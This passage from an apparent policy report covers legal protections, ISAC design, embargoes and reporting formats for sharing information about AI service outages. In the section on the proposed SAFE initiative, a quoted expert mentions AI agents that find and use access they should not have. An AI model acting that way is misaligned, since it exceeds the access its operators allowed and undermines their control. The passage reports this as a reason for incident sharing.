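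A mistake by an outside company is harder to classify. In April 2025, GoDaddy Registry put a hold on Zoom's domain without Zoom's agreement, so the hold was unauthorized in one sense. But the registry acted on a misunderstanding and was not trying to harm Zoom, so it is difficult to call the hold an "effort" to make the service unavailable.

Some outage reports could still qualify because they reveal a security vulnerability, which the act defines as something that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control", meaning a safeguard such as a password check. Nobody needs to have exploited the weakness. If an attacker could have used the software crash behind Cloudflare's November 2025 outage to get past the company's checks, a description of the flaw would qualify, but a description of the database permissions change that led to the crash probably would not.

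The act can apply before the cause is known if the company suspects an attack. DHS and DOJ give an example involving industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as pumps and turbines. If such a system fails earlier than expected and its owner suspects that someone exploited a weakness, the owner can share its logs and operating data under the act. An AI provider could make the same argument, since the definitions are not specific to industrial equipment. But it would need some sign of an attack, because an unexplained failure is not enough.

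The table applies this reasoning to facts an outage report might include. Its answers are judgments, because the guidance does not discuss AI outages.

| Fact in the report | Does the act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses sending a flood of hostile traffic | Yes | Someone is trying to make the service unavailable |
| A bug that lets users skip a login check | Yes, even if nobody has used it | It is a security vulnerability |
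| Server errors with signs of a break-in | Probably, while the suspicion lasts | The errors may help to identify an attack |
| Overload from customers switching providers | No | The customers are using the service as intended |
| A faulty configuration update | No, unless it exposed a security weakness | The company's own staff made the change |
| A cooling failure at a data center | No, unless an attack caused it | There is no hostile action |

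A single report can contain both protected and unprotected facts. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI's supplier made an error during network maintenance, and its defenses against hostile traffic then disrupted the recovery. DHS and DOJ say that a company sharing a defensive measure may explain how to avoid blocking harmless traffic. The supplier could therefore probably share better settings for those defenses under the act, but its account of the maintenance error would have no protection.

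Companies may still share facts the act does not protect, but they face the ordinary legal risks when they do. Congress could extend the act. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, notes that the current text does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but he would add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, which copy a model by training another on its answers. That change would cover more kinds of attack, but to protect reports of ordinary outages, Congress would have to cover loss of service from any cause.

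### Other US protections

The agency CISA also runs the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program, which dates from a 2002 law. Companies submit information about critical infrastructure, meaning systems that society depends on, such as power and communications. If the agency decides that the information qualifies, it is exempt from disclosure laws, and regulators are limited in how they can use it. Nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent, a protection that CISA 2015 lacks, but PCII does not shield a company from lawsuits over the act of sharing. A company can claim both sets of protections for the same information if it meets the conditions for each.

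PCII probably wouldn't help with ordinary outages either. The 2002 law mentions past operational problems and repairs, but in connection with attacks and similar conduct. An AI provider would also have to show that its service counts as critical infrastructure. And PCII protects only what a company gives the government, so it does little to protect an engineer who wants to warn a competitor.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. It limits the use of those reports in lawsuits and by regulators, and exempts them from public disclosure. But according to PolicyRisk's *§681 Definitions* (2026), the act uses the U.S. Code's (2024) general definition of an incident, which is something that jeopardizes a system or its information "without lawful authority". A routing error by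 a company's own staff is unlikely to meet that definition, so a company that reports one can't count on the act's protections.

Companies have also lost a private forum for talking to officials. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had let industry and government meet without the public sessions that US law usually requires of advisory committees. Its 2026 successor, ANCHOR-CI, reportedly does not protect participants from liability. Before disclosing a failure there, a company should check whether another law protects what it plans to say.

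### Lapses and short extensions

Congress originally authorized CISA 2015 for ten years. It has since kept the act going with short extensions:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it through 30 January 2026 in the bill that ended a government shutdown |
| Early 2026 | A spending act extended it to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 |
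| 8 December 2026 | The House introduced another stopgap bill that would extend it again |

Morrison Foerster gives the dates of the act's first lapse, and the Congressional Research Service describes the extension to September. The act will lapse again on 11 December unless Congress extends it in time (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The newest bill would extend it and fund the government through 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

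Accounts differ on how many times the government's cyber information-sharing law has lapsed. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak writes of "a handful". The first lasted six weeks. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Homeland Security committee, introduced a bill to restore the law's protections retroactively for that period. A later renewal may therefore not cover a company that shared information during a lapse.

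Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He told Roll Call he would support one that included his free speech amendment, which would bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict what users post. He has been angry about attempts by CISA, the agency, to influence online moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the law that shares its initials. Paul's amendment might have merit, but it has little to do with whether companies should be able to warn each other about attacks.

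About three dozen business groups asked Congress in November to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They include banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The groups want to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which is described as "must-pass" in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The best argument for ten years is that companies need time to benefit from the contracts, software and staff training that sharing requires. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give lawmakers time to update it for AI.

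The politics may soon change. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Matishak reports that Maggie Hassan is expected to lead the committee. Hassan co-sponsored Peters's original bill for a ten-year extension. The Trump administration has also repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal.

### Did sharing fall?

There is little evidence that it did. Daniel told Roll Call in autumn 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. He had noticed fewer alerts from the agency CISA, but he attributed the drop to cuts in staff and money.

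This is one person's impression, and he leads a group whose members had already agreed to share. He would have a much harder time noticing companies that decided against joining. The lapses were also a weak test of the law's importance, because companies may have expected Congress to renew it. Still, his account includes no sign of the severe damage that the Congressional Research Service had considered possible, such as a collapse of the market for cybersecurity services.

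### Privacy and negligence

Privacy was a major concern when Congress debated the act in 2015. A company must remove only the personal information it knows about, so details it overlooks can reach other companies and several federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews have not found personal information shared in violation of the act. But a company that reviews an indicator and honestly misses a name has not broken the rule, so the reviews may reveal little about how much personal information gets through. The government's automated system probably reduces the amount because it mainly distributes indicators from government agencies and accepts only standard fields.

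Critics can also argue that a legal shield protects careless companies. If a provider tells the agency CISA that attackers got in through a weakness the provider had ignored for a year, a regulator can't use that report to punish the company, and the public can't request a copy. Supporters can reply that without the shield the company might have told nobody. The act also leaves mandatory reporting requirements in place, and law enforcement can still investigate and customers can still sue over the harm.

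The arguments for protecting firms that disclose failures are most convincing when someone else can discover the negligence. They are less convincing for a near miss, because the protected report may be the only evidence outside the company. Aviation regulators accept a similar trade-off when they spare pilots some penalties for reporting their own mistakes.

The objection would be stronger if Congress extended the shield to ordinary outages. A company hit by a cyberattack is partly a victim, but many ordinary outages result from the company's own errors. If the law kept every description of those errors out of court, customers could lose their best evidence. A fairer shield would protect the shared report but leave the original logs and emails available to the courts.

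### Before releasing an outage report

Since no federal shield clearly covers an ordinary outage, a company's lawyers have to limit the risk themselves. They would take these steps:

1. Separate the facts from the legal advice. Engineers write the timeline, cause and remedy. Lawyers put their views on fault and compensation in another document, which stays inside the company.
2. Mark every fact about an attack or security weakness, and treat the rest of the report as unprotected.
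3. Check that CISA 2015 is in force that day. Record what the company sent, when, to whom and why, so that it can later show it met the act's conditions.
4. Choose the recipient and route for the marked facts. If the government needs them, send them through the Department of Homeland Security before discussing them with another agency.
5. Remove prompts, account names and other personal details, unless recipients need them to recognize the threat.
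6. Read the contracts with customers and suppliers. If a confidentiality clause forbids naming a supplier, ask for its consent, or describe the type of service and the region.
7. File any mandatory reports separately, by their own deadlines, because voluntary sharing does not satisfy them.
8. Compare the draft with the status page, messages to customers and statements to investors. Correct any contradictions, and label any cause that engineers have not confirmed.
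9. Share the unprotected facts under a confidentiality agreement if they are not ready for publication. The agreement can stop recipients from passing them on voluntarily, but a court may still order their release.
10. Check the law in every country where recipients work. CISA 2015 can cover sharing with a foreign company but not with a foreign government, and the company may also have to follow local privacy rules.

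## Setting up a standing organization for sharing

Few companies could settle questions of confidentiality, privacy and antitrust quickly enough during an outage to share information in time. A standing organization can settle most of them beforehand in a membership agreement, and employ staff to receive reports and pass them on. The best-established model is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which sectors such as water, finance and healthcare already use, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

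### How an ISAC handles a report

The financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, is one of the oldest. In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged companies to create a center for sharing information about threats to the systems the country depends on. Financial firms launched FS-ISAC the following year as a nonprofit that its members govern and fund.

The work starts when a member sends a report. Suppose a bank notices emails that imitate a payment company. Its analyst submits the sender's address, the time and a copy of the message, and may ask the center to hide the bank's name. The center's staff look for the same address in earlier reports and ask the bank for any missing details. They also check that the address doesn't belong to a legitimate service, because members that blocked it would lose real mail.

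To hide the source, the staff remove the bank's name and anything else that could identify it, such as a logo in a screenshot or a reference to a product that only that bank sells. They then label the warning to limit who may see it and decide how fast to send it. A routine warning can wait for a daily summary or go into an automated feed that members' software reads, while an urgent one justifies a text message or a phone call. Members reply if they have seen the same thing, and the staff would know from 20 replies that the emails are aimed at the whole industry.

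In a crisis, the center holds conference calls. Staff check who is on the line, ask the affected firms for facts, and send a written summary to members who missed the call. Between crises, members practice with made-up scenarios. These exercises may show that a phone number is out of date or that nobody on the night shift has permission to speak.

Keeping one analyst on duty at all times is expensive. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five to six after allowing for holidays and illness. FS-ISAC covers its costs mainly through annual dues that rise with a firm's size. For years it also offered small institutions a free tier with only urgent alerts, and paid tiers with progressively more user accounts and services.

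### One message under the Traffic Light Protocol

Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, the association of incident response teams. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender first.

Suppose the cooling fails at a data center that an AI provider rents in Ohio. The provider could send a different version under each label:

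| Label | Who may see it | What the provider could send |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in the conversation | "Cooling has failed at our landlord's Ohio site. Its engineers suspect a valve but haven't confirmed it." |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | "Our Ohio site is down with a cooling fault. Expect about four hours." |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organization's clients who need to know | "Two of our models will return errors for about four hours. Please turn off automatic retries." |
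| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | "A faulty valve sensor hid a cooling failure from us for 20 minutes. Check yours." |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The finished post-mortem |

The TLP:RED version is frank but of little use to another provider, because the engineer who hears it can't tell the colleagues who would prepare for diverted traffic. TLP:AMBER+STRICT is the best default between operators because those colleagues can see the message and act on it. Some information needs no restriction. Gate 15's *Weekly Security Sprint EP 173. Information Sharing, Strategies, and AI* (2026) lists a quarterly bulletin that the water industry's ISAC and the US Environmental Protection Agency released as TLP:CLEAR.

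TLP labels control only who sees a message. They don't hide the sender's name or stop a recipient's sales team from using what it learns, so the membership agreement needs separate rules on both. TLP is also a convention with no penalties of its own, so a member that ignores a label faces only whatever penalties the agreement sets.

### How word of the PHP flaws got out

In October 2026, a restricted warning about two critical flaws in PHP failed in public. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. OpenAI and the security firm Calif had separately reported the underlying problem on 11 August, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

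The PHP team told distributors and firewall companies about the vulnerabilities early, under an embargo, an agreement to keep the details secret until a set time. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that PHP's developers release source code, but most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which have to package each fix themselves. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare also needed time to write rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update. A PHP Foundation board member said that close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo.

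The information stayed secret until about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. One person who posted them on the forum Hacker News later apologized. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that this user wanted to alert others to an urgent update and did not know about the embargo. Other users leaked information too. The PHP team then moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. In its public notice, quoted in Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026), the team reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public or attacks began.

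Chainguard, a company that supplies secure software packages, published fixed versions at 07:41, more than six hours before everyone else. Other distributors were still preparing theirs, and this was risky for their users because an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, the board member, replied that the reports described only people "probing, trying to exploit". Lorenc also said he had notified the group immediately, but Adermann said nobody had consulted the PHP team.

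The two men may have been describing the same events. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first observed attempts to 17 October, but the PHP Foundation had found no working exploit by the release. The vendors evidently did not all agree on whether attempts alone counted as "exploitation". Barnes considers Chainguard's decision a mistake, on the reasonable ground that someone is always probing, so a rule that lets probing end an embargo would end every embargo.

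Lorenc's one strong point is that his company had found the same flaw in a single night, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. Attackers could have done so too, so the embargo was protecting less than its members supposed. But publishing a fix early still gives more attackers a shortcut to the flaw. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

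The size of the group made a leak more likely. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 20 recipients it is 18%. An organization that shares information about unrepaired weaknesses should tell each company only what it needs to do its job, state the restriction on sharing in the first line of every message, and say who can end an embargo and what evidence they need. The rules should also cover what happens when a member discovers the same flaw on its own.

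Most outage warnings need less secrecy, because customers can already see that the service is down. A near-miss report is more dangerous to disclose if it describes a weakness other providers haven't fixed yet.

### Choices for the founders

Founders can draw members from one sector or several. Members from one sector use the same systems and terms, so they can be brief with one another. But an AI outage can disrupt banks, hospitals and software companies at once, and members of a center for any one of those industries would see only part of it. Founders can combine the two approaches by limiting membership to a small core of AI providers and their main suppliers, then passing warnings to each industry's existing ISAC to interpret. ISACs already exchange information through a national council. According to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*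 (Geller, 2026), the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure takes a broader approach, and its main goal is to change how the US plans for a major cyber crisis.

The US communications industry has tried running information-sharing centers both with the government and without it. Since 1984, COMM-ISAC has brought government agencies together with communications and IT companies. In May 2026, eight companies founded a separate Communications Cybersecurity ISAC (C2 ISAC). AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) lists them as AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo. IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis & Implications of the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center* describes C2 ISAC as open only to the private sector.

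The eight companies' chief information security officers form the organization's first board, and Valerie Moon, who has held leadership roles at the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, runs its daily operations. The founders said they wanted faster and more useful sharing, but they expected to begin work only in June, so it is too early to judge whether they achieved that. Their model gives the largest networks direct control, but a smaller carrier that joins later will have no seat on the first board.

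A government host can contribute intelligence that companies can't obtain themselves, but its priorities can change. After changes in federal support for the Multi-State ISAC, the US state and local governments it serves have had to take more responsibility for their own defenses, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). A government forum doesn't guarantee legal protection either, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out about ANCHOR-CI. For AI outages, a private host is the safer choice because companies would hesitate to discuss their mistakes in front of a regulator.

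Suppose a center costs $2 million a year to run. Five AI providers could pay $200,000 each and 200 customers $5,000 each. If one provider left, the center would lose a tenth of its income, and the remaining four might hesitate to enforce rules against one another. If a government grant covered half the cost and then ended, everyone's fees would have to double. A reserve of six months' spending would give the center time to adjust. Fees should depend on each member's size. Urgent warnings should be free, because customers who don't receive them may keep retrying failed requests, which can make an outage worse for everyone.

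**Whether suppliers and customers sit together.** A supplier often knows why a service failed, but customers may not speak freely about a supplier while it is listening. Founders can include suppliers in outage calls and hold separate meetings for customers. FS-ISAC has a similar program that lets important suppliers communicate with its members without becoming ordinary members. Suppliers may also work with an ISAC for purposes other than sharing information about their own outages. For example, the Center for Internet Security (2026) has started a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC to help governments improve their cyber defenses.

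The rules should specify what members must contribute, because a promise to "share relevant information" is too vague to enforce. An AI group could require a first message within 15 minutes whenever more than 5% of a service's requests fail for ten minutes, an update every hour, and a post-mortem within 30 days. The center could compare those messages with outside monitors and ask about any outage a member didn't report. It can't check near misses this way, so it might ask each member for at least one a quarter and let members submit them anonymously. Customers have less to report, but they can report when their own requests began to fail.

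### The AI centers so far

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the AI-ISAC would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure and would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. A separate private organization also uses the name AI-ISAC, so companies should check which one they are dealing with.

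In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the agency CISA said a draft memo was still moving through the government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov reports that he wanted to avoid both duplicating private groups and producing a result so unsatisfactory that the industry would build "a separate, parallel group."

The center does not appear to have opened since, and it is no longer clear who would lead it. In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). A month later CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force, which experts said could hamper its work with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks,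 energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026, citing Reuters). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes making CISA the lead agency for a new AI sector, which would give AI companies access to more federal services.

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new organization is unnecessary because AI is one of many tools attackers use, and nobody has created an ISAC for each of the others. Its members already discuss AI threats, and the government could send it intelligence today. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center would compete with it for members and attention, but its argument is still convincing for attacks that use AI. It is much less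 convincing when the AI service itself fails, because expertise about attackers won't help much with a routing error or a broken cooling system.

The leading AI developers have a smaller arrangement. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Its members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, several of which would need to talk to each other during an outage. But xAI, now SpaceXAI, was not a member, so the agreement would have been of limited help with the Memphis failure even if it had covered accidents.

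Government guidance has the same emphasis. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI cybersecurity. A July 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues proposes "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons among AI labs, industry and government. The experts who rated such sharing highly for importance ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness, behind cheaper steps such as a public library of security tools and shared incident response plans.

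| Arrangement | Status | What it covers | Room for accidental outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI-ISAC | Planned | AI security threats | Some, if its "incident reports" include accidents |
| IT-ISAC | Operating | Threat intelligence, including AI threats | None in its proposal |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Signed in 2025 | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Only where an outage exposes a security flaw |
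| C2 ISAC | Founded in 2026 | Cyber threats to communications | None in its announcement |
| Gekker and colleagues' proposal | Proposed in 2026 | Threats, security incidents and lessons | Some, if members read "incident" broadly |

### Extending them to accidental outages

The simplest change is to widen the purpose in the center's charter to cover any serious loss or degradation of an AI service "from whatever cause", along with near misses. Members could then report a problem without first having to decide whether they are under attack. The center would need to tell members that US legal protections for sharing cover only part of this wider purpose, so they would have to rely more on a confidentiality agreement.

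The center would also need to involve engineers. Security officers usually receive an ISAC's warnings, and they make up the C2 ISAC's board. But the engineers who run models, networks and data centers know why a service is failing and can redirect its traffic. They should have seats on the board and their own channel. Otherwise, outage reports will go to people who can only forward them.

The center would have to check outage reports after passing them on. Analysts can take an hour to confirm that an address is hostile, because blocking the wrong one does harm. But an outage warning may be useless after an hour, and the sender usually knows for certain that its own service is down. The center could pass on the first message at once, marked "cause unconfirmed", and have its analysts compare reports afterward.

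An existing ISAC could host all this more cheaply than a new organization, since it already has night staff, contracts and a way to reach members. But its staff also handle attacks, and a large attack could pull them away from outages. A separate budget and a named outage lead would reduce that risk. If the AI providers won't join the ISAC, a small organization of their own would be better, even if it cost more.

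Founders can test a draft charter by working through the events of 3 September 2026. Anthropic had identified the cause of its errors by 6:41 a.m. An agreement limited to attacks would have given it no reason to report an infrastructure fault. Under the wider charter, Anthropic would have sent a short TLP:AMBER+STRICT message, and SpaceXAI would have sent another about Memphis. A coordinator with both messages could have asked whether the failed machines were serving Claude. OpenAI would have had up to an hour to prepare for extra traffic before its own routing error at 7:43, though that error may have been unrelated to traffic.

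## Writing incident reports that machines can exchange

On 3 September 2026, Anthropic reported an "infrastructure issue", SpaceXAI an outage at a compute center, and OpenAI a routing error. A person can read all three explanations in a minute, but a program can't tell whether "infrastructure" includes a compute center. To compare the outages, someone also has to find each start time, convert it to the same time zone and type it into a table. IncidentHub's count for the first half of 2026 averages about 1,160 outages a week, too many to enter by hand.

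A common format specifies which facts a report contains and how to write each one. Software can then sort reports by start time, merge two accounts of the same outage, or stop sending requests to a service that is down.

### How STIX and TAXII work

Cybersecurity teams use two standards to exchange machine-readable threat information. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a language for describing threats, and Trusted Automated Exchange of Indicator Information (TAXII) is a method of sending the descriptions.

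A STIX description consists of small objects, each with a type, a unique identifier and the times when someone created and last changed it. Suppose an attacker floods an AI provider's login page from one internet address. The provider could create an object of the type "indicator" with these contents:

- Identifier: a long random code that lets two systems recognize the same record
- Created: 4 March 2026, 14:05 UTC
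- Pattern: any traffic from the address 203.0.113.7
- Valid: from 14:00 that day until 14:00 the next day
- Confidence: 80 out of 100
- Sharing label: TLP:GREEN

A "relationship" object can link the indicator to the malicious software behind the attack, and another company can publish a "sighting" object if it sees the same address. If the address turns out to be harmless, the provider issues a new version of the indicator under the same identifier and marks it as revoked.

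A TAXII server stores these objects in collections and controls which members can read or add to each one. The provider's software posts the indicator over an encrypted web connection. Other members' software regularly checks for new objects and can pass the pattern to a firewall. Nobody has to retype the address, but a mistaken indicator can spread as fast as a correct one.

### The rise and fall of Automated Indicator Sharing

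CISA 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for receiving threat information from companies. That system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), began in 2016. It is free to use, and the agency CISA now runs it. Software checks each submission for personal information and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. AIS hides the sender's identity and passes the indicator on through three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for organizations that have signed a separate collaboration agreement.

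The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has reviewed the program repeatedly. The yearly figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
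| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2022, AIS lost more than half its participants, and the volume of information shared through it fell by 93%. In a 2024 report quoted by The Record, the inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on the agency's lack of a strategy "to recruit and retain data producers".

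The total fell by 9.1 million indicators in 2022, mostly because a federal participant that had shared about 9 million stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. The yearly total adds the collections together, so it probably counts most of the platform's indicators twice. Without the platform's indicators, the 2024 total would be about 1.5 million.

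Many of the indicators were also hard to use. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports interviews with eight participating organizations, which generally said the information was not consistently useful. An indicator might give an address without explaining why it was dangerous or whether it still was. Some indicators pointed to harmless sites, so the agency expanded a list of known good sites to filter out.

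The format was partly to blame, because AIS had few fields and some that would have provided context were restricted or optional. Staffing was also a problem. The program lost two contractor positions in August 2021, and smaller organizations could email a written report but didn't have the staff to convert it into the required format. The agency also could not verify its own indicator counts because it had dropped its reporting dashboard in 2018.

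The agency released a new version in March 2022 with more fields for context and a score showing whether the agency could corroborate an indicator. It shut down the old version in May 2023, and participation fell from 135 to 88 that year. DHS OIG does not connect the two events, but a participant whose security software supported only the old format would have had to upgrade or leave. Agency officials still complained that software vendors supported the latest STIX and TAXII standards inconsistently.

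It is hard to tell whether the new version solved the quality problem. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all private organizations. Those interviewed found AIS useful, but dissatisfied users may already have left. Officials said the volume of indicators bothered users less than the difficulty of finding the ones relevant to their sector.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. That is roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024, although other organizations receive its data through ISACs and commercial products. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) lists the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, both named in the law, as not using AIS to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024.

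In 2025 the agency had no near-term plans to close AIS, even if CISA 2015 lapsed, and it expected to finish weighing the costs and benefits by June 2026. The agency wants to connect AIS to a broader platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. CISA acknowledges that speed was the priority in AIS's early days and that security staff now value context and precision over volume. Defense Daily's *CISA Solicits For Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Platform* reports that the agency has invited companies to propose a prototype.

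### A financial format that covers ordinary failures

The Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) suits outages better. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published it in April 2025. A bank that operates in several countries may have to describe the same failure differently to each regulator, and FIRE offers a single set of questions. It covers all operational incidents, so a bank could use it to report a routing error or a cooling failure.

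The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange* (FIRE, 2025) has 87 items. Six form the header, 18 cover the sender and recipient, 22 the incident, 29 its impact and 12 its causes and remedies. A firm must complete 19 items in its initial report, 33 by the intermediate report and 48 by the final one. The other 39 are optional.

The requirements grow because the firm learns more over time. An hour into an outage, a bank knows when it noticed the problem and which services have stopped. It may need a day to count the affected customers and weeks to find the root cause. If regulators demanded all 48 items at the start, the bank would have to delay its report or guess. Each later report lists what has changed since the previous one, so a regulator can see that a new start time is a correction.

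A data dictionary defines every item precisely. FSB (2025) also provides validation rules, which automatically test reports for inconsistencies. Such a test could catch a report that gives a recovery time earlier than the failure time. The package includes an example in XBRL, a language for digital business reports, but authorities can use another machine-readable format.

Authorities can also rename fields, adopt only part of FIRE and decide which items are essential. This makes FIRE easier to adopt but less of a common format. If two authorities each used 50 of the 87 items, they might have only 13 in common.

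Adoption is hard to find so far. The Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), describes how authorities can adopt the format but names none that have. Before publishing FIRE, the board tested it on anonymized industry data. That is some evidence that the format can describe real incidents, but not that regulators will exchange reports in it.

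AI providers could start using FIRE through their customers. A bank and its supplier can agree that the supplier will use FIRE to report any incident affecting its service, and the FSB suggests that firms outside finance could use it too. An AI provider would probably want a shorter version, since many of the impact items, such as the effect on transactions, were designed for banks.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

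In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition, proposed a reporting system specifically for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft, which they opened to public comment. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would notify affected organizations, look for safeguards that failed repeatedly and publish advice.

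The coalition is mainly concerned with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that existing systems for reporting software flaws don't fit because, when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable because companies rarely publish them.

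SAFE might publish machine-readable policies, along with detection rules and tests that other companies could reuse. But the announcement does not set a format for the reports companies send in, and SAFE would need one to compare incidents automatically.

Outages might fit within SAFE's scope, because the Linux Foundation refers to "AI operational failures" and reviews would cover suppliers as well as models. But the proposed deadlines are too long for warnings during an outage. Cybersecurity Dive gives the example of 72 hours to notify customers, by which time the outages of 3 September would have been over for almost three days. SAFE would be more useful for collecting post-mortems.

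### Why a shared list of causes is difficult

A program can compare start times easily, but it can compare causes only if companies use the same categories in the same way. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, show how well this can work inside one company. The three Microsoft engineers classified all 156 severe incidents on a service that runs AI models for customers, from April to June 2025:

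| Class of cause | Incidents | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty machines, badly configured deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or incorrect request headers, invalid output |
| Operational | 6 | 4% | Faulty rollouts, misconfigured alerts, unbalanced traffic |

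To develop the rules, two people independently labeled about a fifth of the incidents and discussed their disagreements. Five engineers then labeled about 31 incidents each. As a final check, the team relabeled 31 randomly chosen incidents and compared the new labels with the originals.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

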